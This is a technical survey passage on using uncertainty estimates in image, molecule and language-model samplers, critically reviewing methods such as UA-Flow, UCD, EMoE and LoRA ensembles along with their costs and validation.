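A diffusion or flow-matching sampler repeats the same kind of step dozens or hundreds of times. At any step, an uncertainty estimate can change the step's direction, how strongly the sampler follows the requested class, or how much fresh noise it adds. Jazbec and colleagues instead leave the sampler alone and discard images with high uncertainty afterwards. Their results are a useful benchmark for methods that change the sampling steps.

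### What filtering achieves

Their filter, described at the start of the report, generates five extra versions of each image using other plausible model weights and keeps the images whose versions agree most. Each extra version is an example of per-sample commitment.

Three measures appear throughout this research. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real images, so it measures quality. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones, so it measures diversity. On a diffusion model called UViT, keeping 10,000 of 12,000 images gave these results:

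| How the images were chosen | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Agreement between the five versions and the original | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.2% | 67.8% |

The realism and rarity scores measure how an image's features relate to those of real images, and don't use uncertainty. Combining the realism score with the uncertainty estimate lowered the FID to 7.60, while combining the realism score with the rarity score gave 8.26, so the uncertainty estimate seems to add information that the other scores lack. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the mix of classes, since images of some classes are more uncertain and the filter removes more of them.

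The filter adds a lot of computation. With 50 sampling steps, the five extra images add 250 network evaluations to the original 50. Since the filter also discards a sixth of the images, each one it keeps takes 360 evaluations. A faster version generates only one extra image, in 25 steps, which reduces the total to 90. On another model, ADM, this version had an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random selection.

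### Sensitivity to fresh noise

De Vita and Belagiannis (2024), in *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, steer a diffusion model without needing a second set of weights. At a given step, their method does the following:

1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Add fresh noise to this estimate several times, which gives several noisy images that could plausibly have occurred at this step.
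3. Run the network on each of them and calculate, for every pixel, the variance of the noise it predicts.

The sampler then uses this map of variances to adjust the image it is generating. The paper calls the uncertainty aleatoric because the map is meant to measure uncertainty in the data. The weights stay fixed and all the variation comes from the added noise, so the map can't show whether other plausible weights would predict something different.

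The paper describes its guidance inconsistently. Its introduction says that directing the sampler towards regions of high uncertainty improves the images, but its list of contributions says that the guidance focuses on areas of low uncertainty.

A simple calculation suggests why the direction is confusing. Suppose a pixel's values across the training images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². If the network predicts the noise as well as possible, the variance of its predictions is

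( (1 − ᾱₜ) / (ᾱₜ s² + 1 − ᾱₜ) )²

Halfway through the noise schedule, with ᾱₜ = 0.5, this variance is 0.25 for a pixel that varies a lot (s² = 1) and 0.83 for one that hardly varies (s² = 0.1). Nearly every deviation in a predictable pixel comes from the noise, so the network's predictions follow each fresh draw closely. Its predictions vary less for an unpredictable pixel because it can't separate image from noise. A high variance can therefore mark the parts of the image that are easiest to predict.

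A later retest fits this explanation. In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) adapted the method to flow matching, where a similar effect can occur with predicted velocities. They found that its maps were largely inverted on ImageNet, a photograph dataset, where patches with higher scores tended to lie closer to real images (a correlation of −0.47 between score and distance).

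Guidance based on these maps had almost no effect in the retest. FID went from 23.14 to 23.01 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and from 2.13 to 2.18 on CIFAR-10. Recall on ImageNet rose from 0.66 to 0.67, so the guidance didn't reduce diversity there. De Vita and Belagiannis report that guidance improved FID in their diffusion experiments, but the retest used a different kind of model, so it isn't an exact replication. The method needs one extra network evaluation for each noisy copy at each step where it estimates the uncertainty.

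### A flow model that predicts its own error

Lao Beyer and Karaman propose a flow-matching model, UA-Flow, that predicts a variance as well as a velocity for each element of the image. They add an output for the variance to a trained model and fine-tune it with the loss

(ū − u)² / (2σ²) + log σ,

where ū is the predicted velocity, u is the correct one and σ² is the predicted variance. A large error is less costly if the network also predicts a large variance, but the second term penalises large variances everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the network's average squared error.

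This is difficult because nobody knows the correct velocity at a given point between noise and image. It is the average of the velocities for the many pairs of starting noise and training image that pass through or near that point. Suppose two velocities, +1 and −1, are equally common at one point. The average is 0, but even a network that predicts exactly 0 is off by 1 from each of them. An ordinary variance output would learn this spread, which is aleatoric.

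UA-Flow therefore subtracts an estimate of the spread. If the network predicts 0.2, its squared distance from the two velocities averages (0.64 + 1.44)/2 = 1.04. Subtracting the spread of 1 leaves 0.04, the square of the network's actual error, 0.2. This remainder is closer to epistemic uncertainty, because it would vanish if the network had learned the average perfectly. However, it also includes errors that arise because the network is too small or was trained too briefly, which more data might not reduce.

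UA-Flow estimates the spread by comparing each training image with the others in its batch, which works only partly. In the first tenth of generation, where the correction is largest, a batch of 2 images recovered 17% of the value found with 65,536 images, and a batch of 1,024 recovered 78%. In the second tenth, the correction is only about 2% of the predicted variance, and after that it is practically zero.

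The correction disappears because, once an image begins to emerge from the noise, usually only one training image fits it closely. The estimated average is then almost the same as that image's velocity. An ideal model would also average over the many possible images outside the training set that could fit. So for most of the process, UA-Flow learns nearly the same variance as an ordinary variance output. Part of that variance comes from details that even an ideal model couldn't predict, so UA-Flow measures a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

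### Carrying the variance through the steps

To get an uncertainty map for the finished image, Lao Beyer and Karaman start with a variance of zero, because the starting noise is known, and update it along the way:

new variance = old variance + (σΔt)² + 2Δt · J · old variance

Here Δt is the length of a step, and J measures how much an element's velocity changes when the element itself changes. The second term adds the uncertainty of the current velocity. The third accounts for the flow's effect on earlier uncertainty. If the flow pulls nearby points together, J is negative and the variance shrinks. Calculating J for every element would take too long, so the method estimates it by nudging all the elements at once in random directions.

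The update treats the velocity error at each step as independent of the errors before it. Redrawing the weights at every token of a text relies on the same assumption. Suppose σ is 1, J is 0 and the sampler takes 50 steps of length 0.02. Independent errors add up to a variance of 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, but if the network makes the same error at every step, the variance is 1. Doubling the number of steps also halves the variance for independent errors. This matters less when the map is only used to rank images generated with the same number of steps.

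The map works better as a filter than the other methods that score individual pixels or elements. Its correlation with distance from real images is 0.54 on ImageNet patches, compared with 0.18 for BayesDiff. Estimating the map adds about 25% to the computation for an image, whereas Jazbec and colleagues' filter uses almost seven times the original computation in the same comparison.

The researchers also used UA-Flow to stop a simulated robot when uncertainty exceeded a threshold. With the strictest threshold, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of the attempts it completed, up from 62.7% without stopping. But the rule stopped 87.8% of all attempts, and the figures imply that about 59% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded.

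### Steering towards low predicted variance

Guidance doesn't need the accumulated map. It uses the variance that the network predicts at the current step, and pushes the unfinished image in the direction in which this variance falls fastest:

new velocity = ū + bₜ w ∇f, with f = −(average predicted variance)²

The number w sets the strength of the push. In this paper, t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image). On a straight path between the two, bₜ is (1 − t)/t, so the push is strongest early and fades to zero. A higher predicted variance changes the next step directly, and the push is always toward lower uncertainty.

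Image models usually already use another kind of guidance, called classifier-free guidance. The network predicts one velocity for the requested class and another without any class, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

velocity = (1 + λ) × velocity with class − λ × velocity without class

The next table shows how uncertainty guidance changed the results on ImageNet at three values of λ. For each λ, the results are for the w that gave the lowest FID.

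| λ | FID without / with | Precision without / with | Recall without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.14 / 18.79 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 10.31 / 8.65 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 5.34 / 5.00 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.54 |

Uncertainty guidance improves quality and reduces diversity in every case. Lao Beyer and Karaman note that the images also become more typical of their class and have simpler backgrounds. However, increasing λ has a much larger effect. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 without uncertainty guidance lowers the FID to 10.31, and raising it further to 0.75 lowers the FID to 4.48, which is better than any result in the table.

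Uncertainty guidance would be more useful for models without class labels, since they can't use class-based classifier-free guidance. But in the only test on such a model, with CIFAR-10, it worsened the FID from 2.13 to 2.43.

The gains may also have little to do with epistemic uncertainty, because uncertainty guidance kept most of its benefit when the researchers removed the correction for the aleatoric spread. The method applies the push at every second step and calculates a gradient through the network each time. The 25% above covers only the uncertainty estimate, not this extra computation.

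### Letting the variance set the guidance strength

A second method from the same paper leaves the direction of classifier-free guidance alone and uses the predicted variances to choose λ at each step. If σ₁ is the predicted standard deviation of the velocity with the class and σ₀ the one without it, the combined velocity has a variance of about

( (1 + λ)σ₁ − λσ₀ )²

The sampler uses the value of λ, up to a fixed maximum, that minimises the sum of this quantity over all elements. With a single element, σ₁ = 1 and σ₀ = 1.5, the variance is (1 − 0.5λ)², so the sampler uses λ = 2, which makes the variance zero. If σ₀ is smaller than σ₁, it uses λ = 0.

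The formula assumes that the errors of the two velocities are almost perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, the variance in the example would be (1 + λ)² + 2.25λ², which is 1 at λ = 0 and 18 at λ = 2, so the sampler should use no guidance. In support of the assumption, Lao Beyer and Karaman report a correlation of 0.993 between the two predicted velocities. But two predictions can be nearly the same and still have unrelated errors, because most of what they have in common may be correct.

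The method does somewhat better than a fixed λ. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, its best FID was 4.30, against 4.48 for the best fixed value. Recall rose from 0.50 to 0.52, while precision fell from 0.78 to 0.77. Combined with APG, a version of guidance designed to prevent oversaturated colours, it lowered the best FID from 4.18 to 3.98. It also prevents the severe loss of quality that a large fixed λ causes. The extra computation should be small, because classifier-free guidance already evaluates the network with and without the class.

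Here the correction for aleatoric spread does matter, because without it the best FID was 4.67, worse than with a fixed λ. The chosen λ is usually small early in sampling and larger later. A good control would be a fixed schedule that raises λ in the same way for every image, to separate the benefit of measuring uncertainty from the benefit of guiding less at the start.

### Adding less noise to molecules

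Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, use uncertainty to change the random part of each sampling step. Their samplers generate the types and positions of a molecule's atoms, and a small displacement of an atom can break a chemical rule.

At each step, a diffusion sampler of this kind adds fresh noise with a standard deviation σ. They argue that the network's own uncertainty acts as further noise. If its prediction has a standard deviation τ, and κ is the factor by which the step multiplies that prediction, the step's total variance is

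σ² + κ²τ²

This excess builds up. By their formula, if the network's uncertainty adds 10% to the variance at every step, the divergence between the intended and the actual sampling process grows by about 0.14 per step for a molecule with 60 coordinates, and by about 140 over 1,000 steps. (That measures the whole path, and the difference between the finished molecules can be much smaller.)

At every step, UCD runs the network several times with dropout to estimate τ, then reduces the added noise to compensate. The published algorithm gives the exact rule only as an unspecified function Φ, but the formula suggests adding noise with standard deviation √(σ² − κ²τ²). If σ is 0.10 and κτ is 0.06, the total standard deviation without a correction is about 0.117. Reducing the standard deviation of the added noise to 0.08 brings the total back to 0.10.

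UCD counts as using uncertainty during sampling, since more disagreement between the dropout passes would reduce the noise in the next step. This uncertainty is epistemic to the extent that dropout approximates a posterior. Wan and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty more broadly to include noise in the training data, which is usually classed as aleatoric.

They added UCD to three existing models and generated 10,000 small molecules with each. A molecule counts as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds. The last column is the published share of molecules that are both valid and distinct, divided by the share that are valid.

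| Model | Stable, without / with UCD | Valid, without / with UCD | Distinct among the valid, without / with UCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 82.0% / 87.2% | 91.9% / 94.3% | 98.7% / 98.5% |
| GeoLDM | 89.4% / 91.4% | 93.8% / 95.7% | 98.8% / 97.3% |
| RADM | 87.3% / 88.4% | 94.1% / 96.4% | 97.4% / 95.2% |

More of the molecules were stable and valid, but more were also duplicates. For RADM, the duplicates almost cancelled the gain, so the share of molecules that were both valid and distinct rose only from 91.7% to 91.8%. UCD also helped RADM generate molecules with a requested property. The average error fell on all six properties tested, for example from 0.814 to 0.773 for the dipole moment, which measures the separation between a molecule's positive and negative charges.

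On a dataset of larger, drug-like molecules, UCD raised the share of atoms with the right number of bonds in RADM's samples from 85.0% to 89.2%. The share is only 86.5% for the real molecules in the dataset, so a sampler that matched the data more closely should approach that figure and not overshoot it. UCD may therefore be concentrating the samples on the easiest molecules. Reducing the noise by a fixed amount might have the same effect.

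The explanation in terms of extra noise is doubtful too. An ordinary sampler uses one fixed network, whose errors are systematic rather than random. If the network tends to move a certain atom too far to the left, it will do so whenever it gets the same input, and adding less noise won't correct the position. Wan and colleagues started the sampler from real molecules with varying amounts of noise added and found that quality fell as the noise increased. They take this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty accumulates, but systematic errors would accumulate as well.

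Running the network with dropout adds some randomness. But if the sampler averages ten independent passes, the average has a tenth of the variance of a single pass, so subtracting the full τ² removes far more noise than the passes add.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the noise correction. UCD also requires a network with dropout and uses several passes to estimate each prediction, and either change could improve the molecules. The results for the original models come from earlier papers, so differences in training may also affect the comparison. It would help to add one control that averages the dropout passes without changing the noise, and another that reduces the noise by the same amount everywhere without measuring uncertainty.

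Wan and colleagues compared two sources of the uncertainty estimate. With a last-layer Laplace approximation instead of dropout, EDM produced 82.9% stable molecules, barely more than the 82.0% it produces on its own. They suggest that the Laplace version captures only the uncertainty in the final layer. With dropout, three passes gave 86.7% and thirty gave 87.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

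They describe the number of network evaluations as unchanged because the number of sampling steps stays the same, but the default setting uses ten dropout passes in each step. The time per step rises only from 79 milliseconds with three passes to 81 with ten and 100 with thirty, because the hardware can run many passes in parallel.

### Experts that disagree about a prompt

Some text-to-image models contain several versions of certain layers, called experts, and normally blend the outputs of the ones that best suit the prompt. *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) uses these experts as a ready-made ensemble. Its main model has four experts, assembled from image models that others had already trained and published.

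EMoE separates the experts at the first layer that contains them, so a single prompt produces four different paths through the network. After the first denoising step, EMoE measures the variance between the paths' internal representations in the middle of the network. Because all four paths start from the same noise, this variance comes only from the experts, and Berry and colleagues interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. It can also reflect differences in style, since the experts come from separately published models, but experts from a single model family still gave a useful signal in a further test.

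EMoE uses this uncertainty to score the prompt, not to steer the image. After calculating it, the faster version blends the experts as in ordinary generation, so the amount of disagreement doesn't affect the image. A service could still use the score to refuse a prompt before running the remaining 24 steps. The faster version takes 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary model. A slower version takes about 12 seconds and generates four images per prompt. In that version, the choice of expert affects the image, but the amount of disagreement still doesn't.

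On 40,000 English prompts, the uncertainty score predicted only small differences in how well the image matched the text. The average match, measured with CLIP, fell from 31.6 for the quarter of prompts with the lowest uncertainty to 31.2 for the quarter with the highest. Differences between languages were much larger. English prompts had an average match of 31.4 and an uncertainty of 0.37, compared with 16.4 and 0.48 for prompts translated into Finnish. A Finnish prompt had a higher uncertainty than an English one about 74% of the time. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average match had a correlation of −0.79.

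Some words reduce the uncertainty. Nearly 47% of the Finnish prompts containing "pizza", a word Finnish shares with English, were in the lowest quarter for uncertainty. Images for such prompts often matched the text better than images for random Finnish prompts.

Because EMoE doesn't change the sampler, it doesn't reduce the variety of images for a given prompt. But a service that refused prompts with high estimated uncertainty would reject more requests in Finnish than in English, including some the model could have handled.

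## Cost and validation in large models

EMoE needs little computation to build its ensemble because other people had already trained its four experts. A developer with a single large language model has to create, store and run plausible variants of it, and also test whether their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty.

### Storing ten variants

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten copies take up 1.4 TB. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that even five large language models are too many to keep in memory in many settings. They propose an ensemble of low-rank adapters instead.

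*ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) puts a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 70B at about 400 MB, so ten of them add only 4 GB. An output head for the same model is larger. It has one weight for each pairing of the model's 8,192 features with its roughly 128,000 vocabulary tokens, which makes about 1.05 billion weights, or 2.1 GB.

| Ten variants | Memory for weights | What all ten have in common |
|---|---|---|
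| Full copies | 1,400 GB | Usually the training data, and also the pretraining if they come from one base model |
| Rank-16 adapters | 144 GB | All 70 billion original weights |
| Output heads | 159 GB | Everything before the last matrix |

Output heads take more memory than adapters but vary less of the model. Adapters reach many layers, but a rank-16 adapter can change a matrix along only 16 of its 8,192 input directions. Full copies can differ in every weight, but ten copies fine-tuned from one base model still inherit its mistakes. The extra memory for full copies is therefore most useful if the developer also pretrains each copy separately.

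### Running them for every token

Suppose the sampler generates 500 tokens with ten variants. Using one variant throughout takes 500 forward passes (runs of the network for one new token), the same as ordinary sampling. Averaging ten full models or ten adapters at every token takes 5,000. Reweighting the variants after each token also takes 5,000, because it requires every variant's probability for that token. Ten output heads need only 500 passes through the main network, and the nine extra heads add about 13% to the arithmetic.

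Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph say an adapter ensemble has almost the same computational overhead as the original model. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which tests a similar design, notes that every member still needs its own forward pass. Both can be true, depending on how busy the hardware is. Hardware generating a single text spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and ten adapters can share one reading of the 140 GB of weights, so ten passes may take little longer than one. But a busy service already shares each reading among many users' requests, so generating ten variants of one answer uses capacity that could have served nine other requests.

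A fair comparison for per-step averaging is one model that uses the same 5,000 passes to write ten answers and choose among them. When Daheim and colleagues made a similar comparison with small translation models, most of the gain from per-step averaging disappeared when the models sampled at random. They also mention two practical obstacles. Models that don't fit together on one processor must exchange predictions at every token, and some commercial services don't return token probabilities.

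Choosing among finished texts avoids both obstacles but takes more comparisons than token-level averaging. With four models and 20 candidates from each, the pooled version takes 80 × 80 = 6,400 comparisons and the within-model version takes 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600. Token-level averaging produces 20 candidates in total, so it takes 20 × 20 = 400.

### Why the variants can't share a cache

In each attention layer, a language model computes a key and a value for every token. These are lists of numbers that later tokens use to find and read the relevant earlier text. They stay the same as the text grows, so the sampler stores them in a key-value cache and only has to process the newest token. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) gives the formula for the keys under an adapter:

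K = X(W + Δ),

where X is the input to the layer, W the original weights and Δ the adapter's change to them.

Two variants can share a cache exactly only if they have the same X and the same Δ. If they write different words, X differs from the first different word onwards, and they have only the prompt in common. Even for the prompt, different adapters have a different Δ and therefore different keys. The layer's output also changes, so X differs in the layers above. For this reason, *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) includes the adapter among the properties a server must check before reusing a cache.

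For a prompt of 32,000 tokens on Llama 3 8B, Wang, Ren and Gui give a cache size of 4 GB per adapter, or 64 GB for 16 adapters. Llama 3.1 70B stores the same amount in each layer but has 80 layers instead of 32, so ten adapters would need about 100 GB of cache, 25 times as much as the adapters themselves. Ten ordinary answers from one model can share a single 10 GB cache of the prompt. Per-sample commitment therefore takes extra computation and memory if the user wants ten answers from ten variants, because the server has to process and store the prompt ten times.

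Several systems share part of the cache anyway. Wang, Ren and Gui's ForkKV stores one large cache computed with the original weights and a small correction for each adapter, which reduces the 64 GB to about 5 GB. The result is exact only in the first layer, but on a test of calling software tools it lowered accuracy by 1.6%, compared with 21.0% when the adapters shared the whole cache. *LRAgent* (2026) splits the values in a similar way and shares the keys completely.

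In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) tested full sharing on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An adapter for school mathematics solved 49.8% of problems with the original model's cache, compared with 54.4% with its own. A second adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points. With an 8,000-token prompt and a precomputed cache, the first token of the answer arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486. But the software copied the cache for every adapter, so it still stored the prompt once per adapter.

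These accuracy figures don't establish whether sharing a cache is safe for an ensemble. They come from systems whose adapters perform different tasks, and the tests check whether each adapter still performs its own. An ensemble's adapters all perform the same task, and the sampler relies on differences between them. A shared cache gives every adapter the original model's encoding of the prompt, which could make them agree more than they should.

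If a sampler draws new weights at every token, as TokUR assumes, the cached keys and values become out of date whenever the new weights affect them. Recomputing them at every token of a 200-token answer means processing 20,100 tokens instead of 200, not counting the prompt. Keeping the old ones makes each token depend on weights from several draws instead of one. Output heads and epinets avoid both problems because all their variants can share one cache.

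### No true posterior to compare with

Deleu and colleagues could check their results on the smallest causal graphs against the exact posterior, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model with 70 billion weights. Training more networks doesn't provide it either, because this finds several good settings of the weights but not how probable each one is.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks such as accuracy, calibration and error detection, which can improve for reasons other than better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In most of the experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble*, a single network with one adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 full networks. A single network has no other members to disagree with, so good calibration is not evidence that an ensemble's disagreement measures ignorance. *LoRA-Ensemble* also suggests that ensembling may not improve calibration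 in very large networks as it does in small ones, so it is risky to extrapolate from experiments on small networks.

*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trained five adapters on Mistral 7B and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Because the answers are short, this test, like those of Bayesian adapters, can't show how errors combine over a long text.

### From single steps to whole outputs

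Suppose a method gives an interval for the right probability at each step, and each interval contains it 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 intervals for a 20-step output are correct is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. For a 200-token output, the chance is about 1 in 29,000.

The errors may not be independent, so if each of 20 steps has 95% coverage, the share of outputs covered at every step can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if the errors at every step fall in the same outputs, and 0% if every error falls in a different output.

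Guaranteeing 95% coverage for the whole output without assuming independence requires 99.75% coverage for each of the 20 intervals. With normally distributed errors, such intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as 95% intervals. They are also hard to check, because a test with 100 networks is too small to detect the allowed error rate of one in 400.

The polynomial surrogate of Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues had a coverage of 0.77 for the additive, so its coverage for whole recipes can't be higher than that, however good the other three steps are. On the 17-token arithmetic task, a coverage of 68% per step would leave about 0.1% of the outputs covered at every step if the errors were independent.

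Correlation between errors at different steps also affects how uncertain the probability of a whole output is. If each step's probability may be off by about 10%, then over 20 steps, errors in the same direction multiply to a factor of 6.7, while independent errors typically give a factor of about 1.5. A better method than combining the uncertainties of individual steps is to calculate the probability of the whole output under each plausible model and measure the spread. This keeps the correlations, but every model has to process the whole text.

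### Detecting errors and avoiding them

An uncertainty score can detect errors well and still be useless to a sampler. Suppose a model answers all of 100 easy questions correctly but only 20 of 100 hard ones. Every answer to an easy question has an uncertainty of 0.1, and every answer to a hard question has 0.9. A wrong answer gets a higher score than a correct one 92% of the time (counting ties as half), which would be an excellent result in most of the tests described so far.

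Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 20% of the time, and its uncertainty score depends only on the question. If the sampler generates 16 answers to a hard question and picks the least uncertain, its accuracy stays at 20%, because all 16 have the same score and the choice is random. The score can identify hard questions, but a sampler needs one that distinguishes good continuations from bad ones for the same question.

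This may partly explain why TokUR's summed epistemic score was good at detecting wrong answers to competition problems, but using it to choose among 16 answers solved only a few more problems than generating a single answer. A more relevant test would compare scores only between answers to the same question. Even that might not be enough, because a sampler that searches for low uncertainty will also find texts whose uncertainty the score underestimates.

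### How much repeated training runs differ

One proposed check doesn't look at individual outputs at all. Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, ask how much the quality of the learned distribution depends on the accidents of training. If D is a measure of how close a model's distribution is to the real one, and θ is the random starting point of training, they define the model's uncertainty as the variance of D over θ:

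U = E[ D(θ)² ] − E[ D(θ) ]²

For D, they use a precision-recall curve, which shows a model's precision at each level of recall. They train many models that differ only in their starting points, draw a curve for each, and report the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of precision at each recall level. A wide range means that the result depends heavily on the starting point.

They tested this by training 30 small diffusion models for each setting on points in a plane that form eight clusters around a ring. Networks with two or four blocks of layers had narrower ranges than those with one or eight. Four blocks gave significantly higher precision than two on 44.2% of the curve. With four blocks, the range also widened as the number of training points fell from 10,000 to 2,500, as it should if it reflects epistemic uncertainty.

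However, the measure can miss important disagreement. Suppose the eight clusters are equally common and equally easy to learn, and each model omits a different one. All the models then have the same curve, so the measured uncertainty is zero, although they disagree about which clusters exist. The range also doesn't show which outputs are doubtful, so a sampler couldn't use it to decide on its next step. Morales and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept for comparing architectures. Using it for a 70-billion-parameter model would require 30 full training runs.

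### Getting more information from each answer

Many measures of uncertainty require a language model to answer the same question several times, and much of that work produces the same answer in different words. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, discourage such repetition while the model writes. At each token, their sampler uses

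adjusted log-probability = log-probability − λ × similarity to the closest earlier answer

A second network judges the similarity. Park and Cho trained it to recognise whether an unfinished answer and an earlier answer imply each other.

The penalty makes unusual answers too common, so each answer gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its adjusted probability. If the penalty makes an answer four times as likely, that answer counts a quarter as much in the estimate.

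The tests cover two measures of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, treated here as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. For the epistemic measure, the model is given the question again with its first answer in the prompt. If the model has learned the subject well, the first answer shouldn't influence the second, so dependence between the two is a sign that it hasn't. The reasoning is the same as in the rabbit-or-duck example.

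The next table shows how often each measure gave a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one, for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy used 16 answers, and the epistemic measure used 8 pairs.

| Questions | Semantic entropy, ordinary / steered | Epistemic measure, ordinary / steered |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 68% / 77% | 61% / 68% |
| TriviaQA | 79% / 84% | 49% / 54% |
| AmbigQA | 70% / 76% | 56% / 56% |
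| TruthfulQA | 88% / 89% | 58% / 63% |

Steering improves estimates of semantic entropy more reliably than estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Park and Cho call the epistemic gains modest, and most of them are no larger than the variation between subsamples of questions. They also claim that steering greatly reduces the number of sampled answers needed, but their main experiments give every method the same number. In those experiments, steered answers cover more meanings and usually give better estimates, but Park and Cho don't measure how many fewer answers a user would need.

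The method also slows sampling. The answers have to come one after another, because each depends on the earlier ones, and the second network has to check several candidate tokens against every earlier answer. With 20 candidates and 15 earlier answers, a single token requires 300 comparisons.

The steered texts are meant for estimating uncertainty, not for users to read. When asked for a way to measure how fast the universe expands, the Llama model gave two methods without steering. With steering, it added a third valid method but also gave several nonsensical answers. The weights adjust the uncertainty estimate to account for such answers but don't remove them from the text.

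### Uncertainty as avoidable loss

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, define epistemic uncertainty by what it costs the user. They start with a loss that says how bad an output y′ is, and compare the best expected loss now with the expected loss after learning which model θ is right:

epistemic uncertainty = min over y′ of E[ loss(y′, θ) ] − E[ min over y′ of loss(y′, θ) ]

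Suppose a rare word has two equally plausible meanings. Under one, translation A is right 90% of the time and B 10%, and under the other, these rates are reversed. If a wrong translation has a loss of 1, either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. Someone who knew the meaning would have an expected loss of 0.1, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.4 and the remaining 0.1 is aleatoric. If the loss treats "big" and "large" as equally good, disagreement about which to use doesn't increase the uncertainty, as it would with most token-based measures.

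The method gives the language model a few example translations and asks it to invent more, then measures how much the expected loss would fall if the invented examples were real. It therefore doesn't need several sets of weights, and it also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

Wang and Holmes used the measure to decide which English sentences to translate into Tamil or Kurdish with a more expensive prompt, which contained 128 real examples instead of four. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using the longer prompt for the sentences with the highest epistemic uncertainty gave significantly better results than using it for randomly chosen sentences. Choosing sentences by total uncertainty was not always better than choosing at random, as one would expect if some of that uncertainty is irreducible.

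This is a more direct check than error detection, because it supplies the missing information and tests whether the flagged sentences improve more than the others. It doesn't require a true posterior either. But the estimate took about 60 short translations per sentence, so the method saves money only if the extra examples are expensive to obtain or process.

The measure also depends on examples that the model itself generates. If a model confidently mistranslates a word, these examples will probably contain the same mistake, and the estimated uncertainty will be low. Wang and Holmes check for overconfidence by comparing the loss expected under the model with the actual loss. They ran this check on question answering with Llama 3.1 70B, so it is practical for large models, but it tests total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone.

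The method sends a question to a different prompt, and no token within an answer depends on the uncertainty. A sampler could use the same definition of uncertainty to compare two continuations, but it would need dozens of extra generations for each choice.

### The size of the models tested

The table lists the largest model for each main mechanism in the earlier sections, where a size is stated. Sizes are parameter counts unless otherwise noted.

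| Mechanism | Largest model | What the uncertainty changed |
|---|---|---|
| Flow network with an adjusted reward | A network for peptides, DNA and proteins | The trained policy |
| Several policies in one flow network (TS-GFN) | A network for 120-bit strings | The objects built during training |
| Epinet in a flow network | A small Transformer for strings of parentheses | The objects built during training |
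| Polynomial surrogate | A GRU with 64 hidden units | Nothing, since the sampler is untested |
| Averaging at every token over learned weights | 261 million | Every token's probabilities |
| Choosing among texts from several models | 2.5 billion with a learned posterior, 9 billion without | Which finished text the user gets |
| Favouring agreement between prompts or models | 14 billion | The text, during generation |
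| Steering with altered weights (TokUR) | Probably 1 billion | Which partial answers continue |
| Random-set predictions | 7 billion | Nothing, beyond the conversion to ordinary probabilities |
| Bounds from five adapters | 9 billion | The search, and whether the system commits to one answer |
| Ensemble of reward models | 1.4 billion | Which finished answer the system returns |
| Repeated scoring during a search | 8 billion | Which partial answers get more attention |
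| Predicted variance in flow matching | A model for images of 256 by 256 pixels | The direction of a step or the guidance strength |
| Dropout variance in molecule diffusion | A model for drug-like molecules | The noise added at each step |

The largest model whose text depended on disagreement during generation has 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. The disagreement was between two prompts or two separately developed models, which is a weak substitute for a posterior. Tests with adapters or repeated scores used models with at most 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table covers only published experiments, and companies may use such samplers without publishing the details.

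The table leaves out *GFlowRL*, which trained much larger language models as flow networks, because it doesn't estimate how uncertain the reward is.
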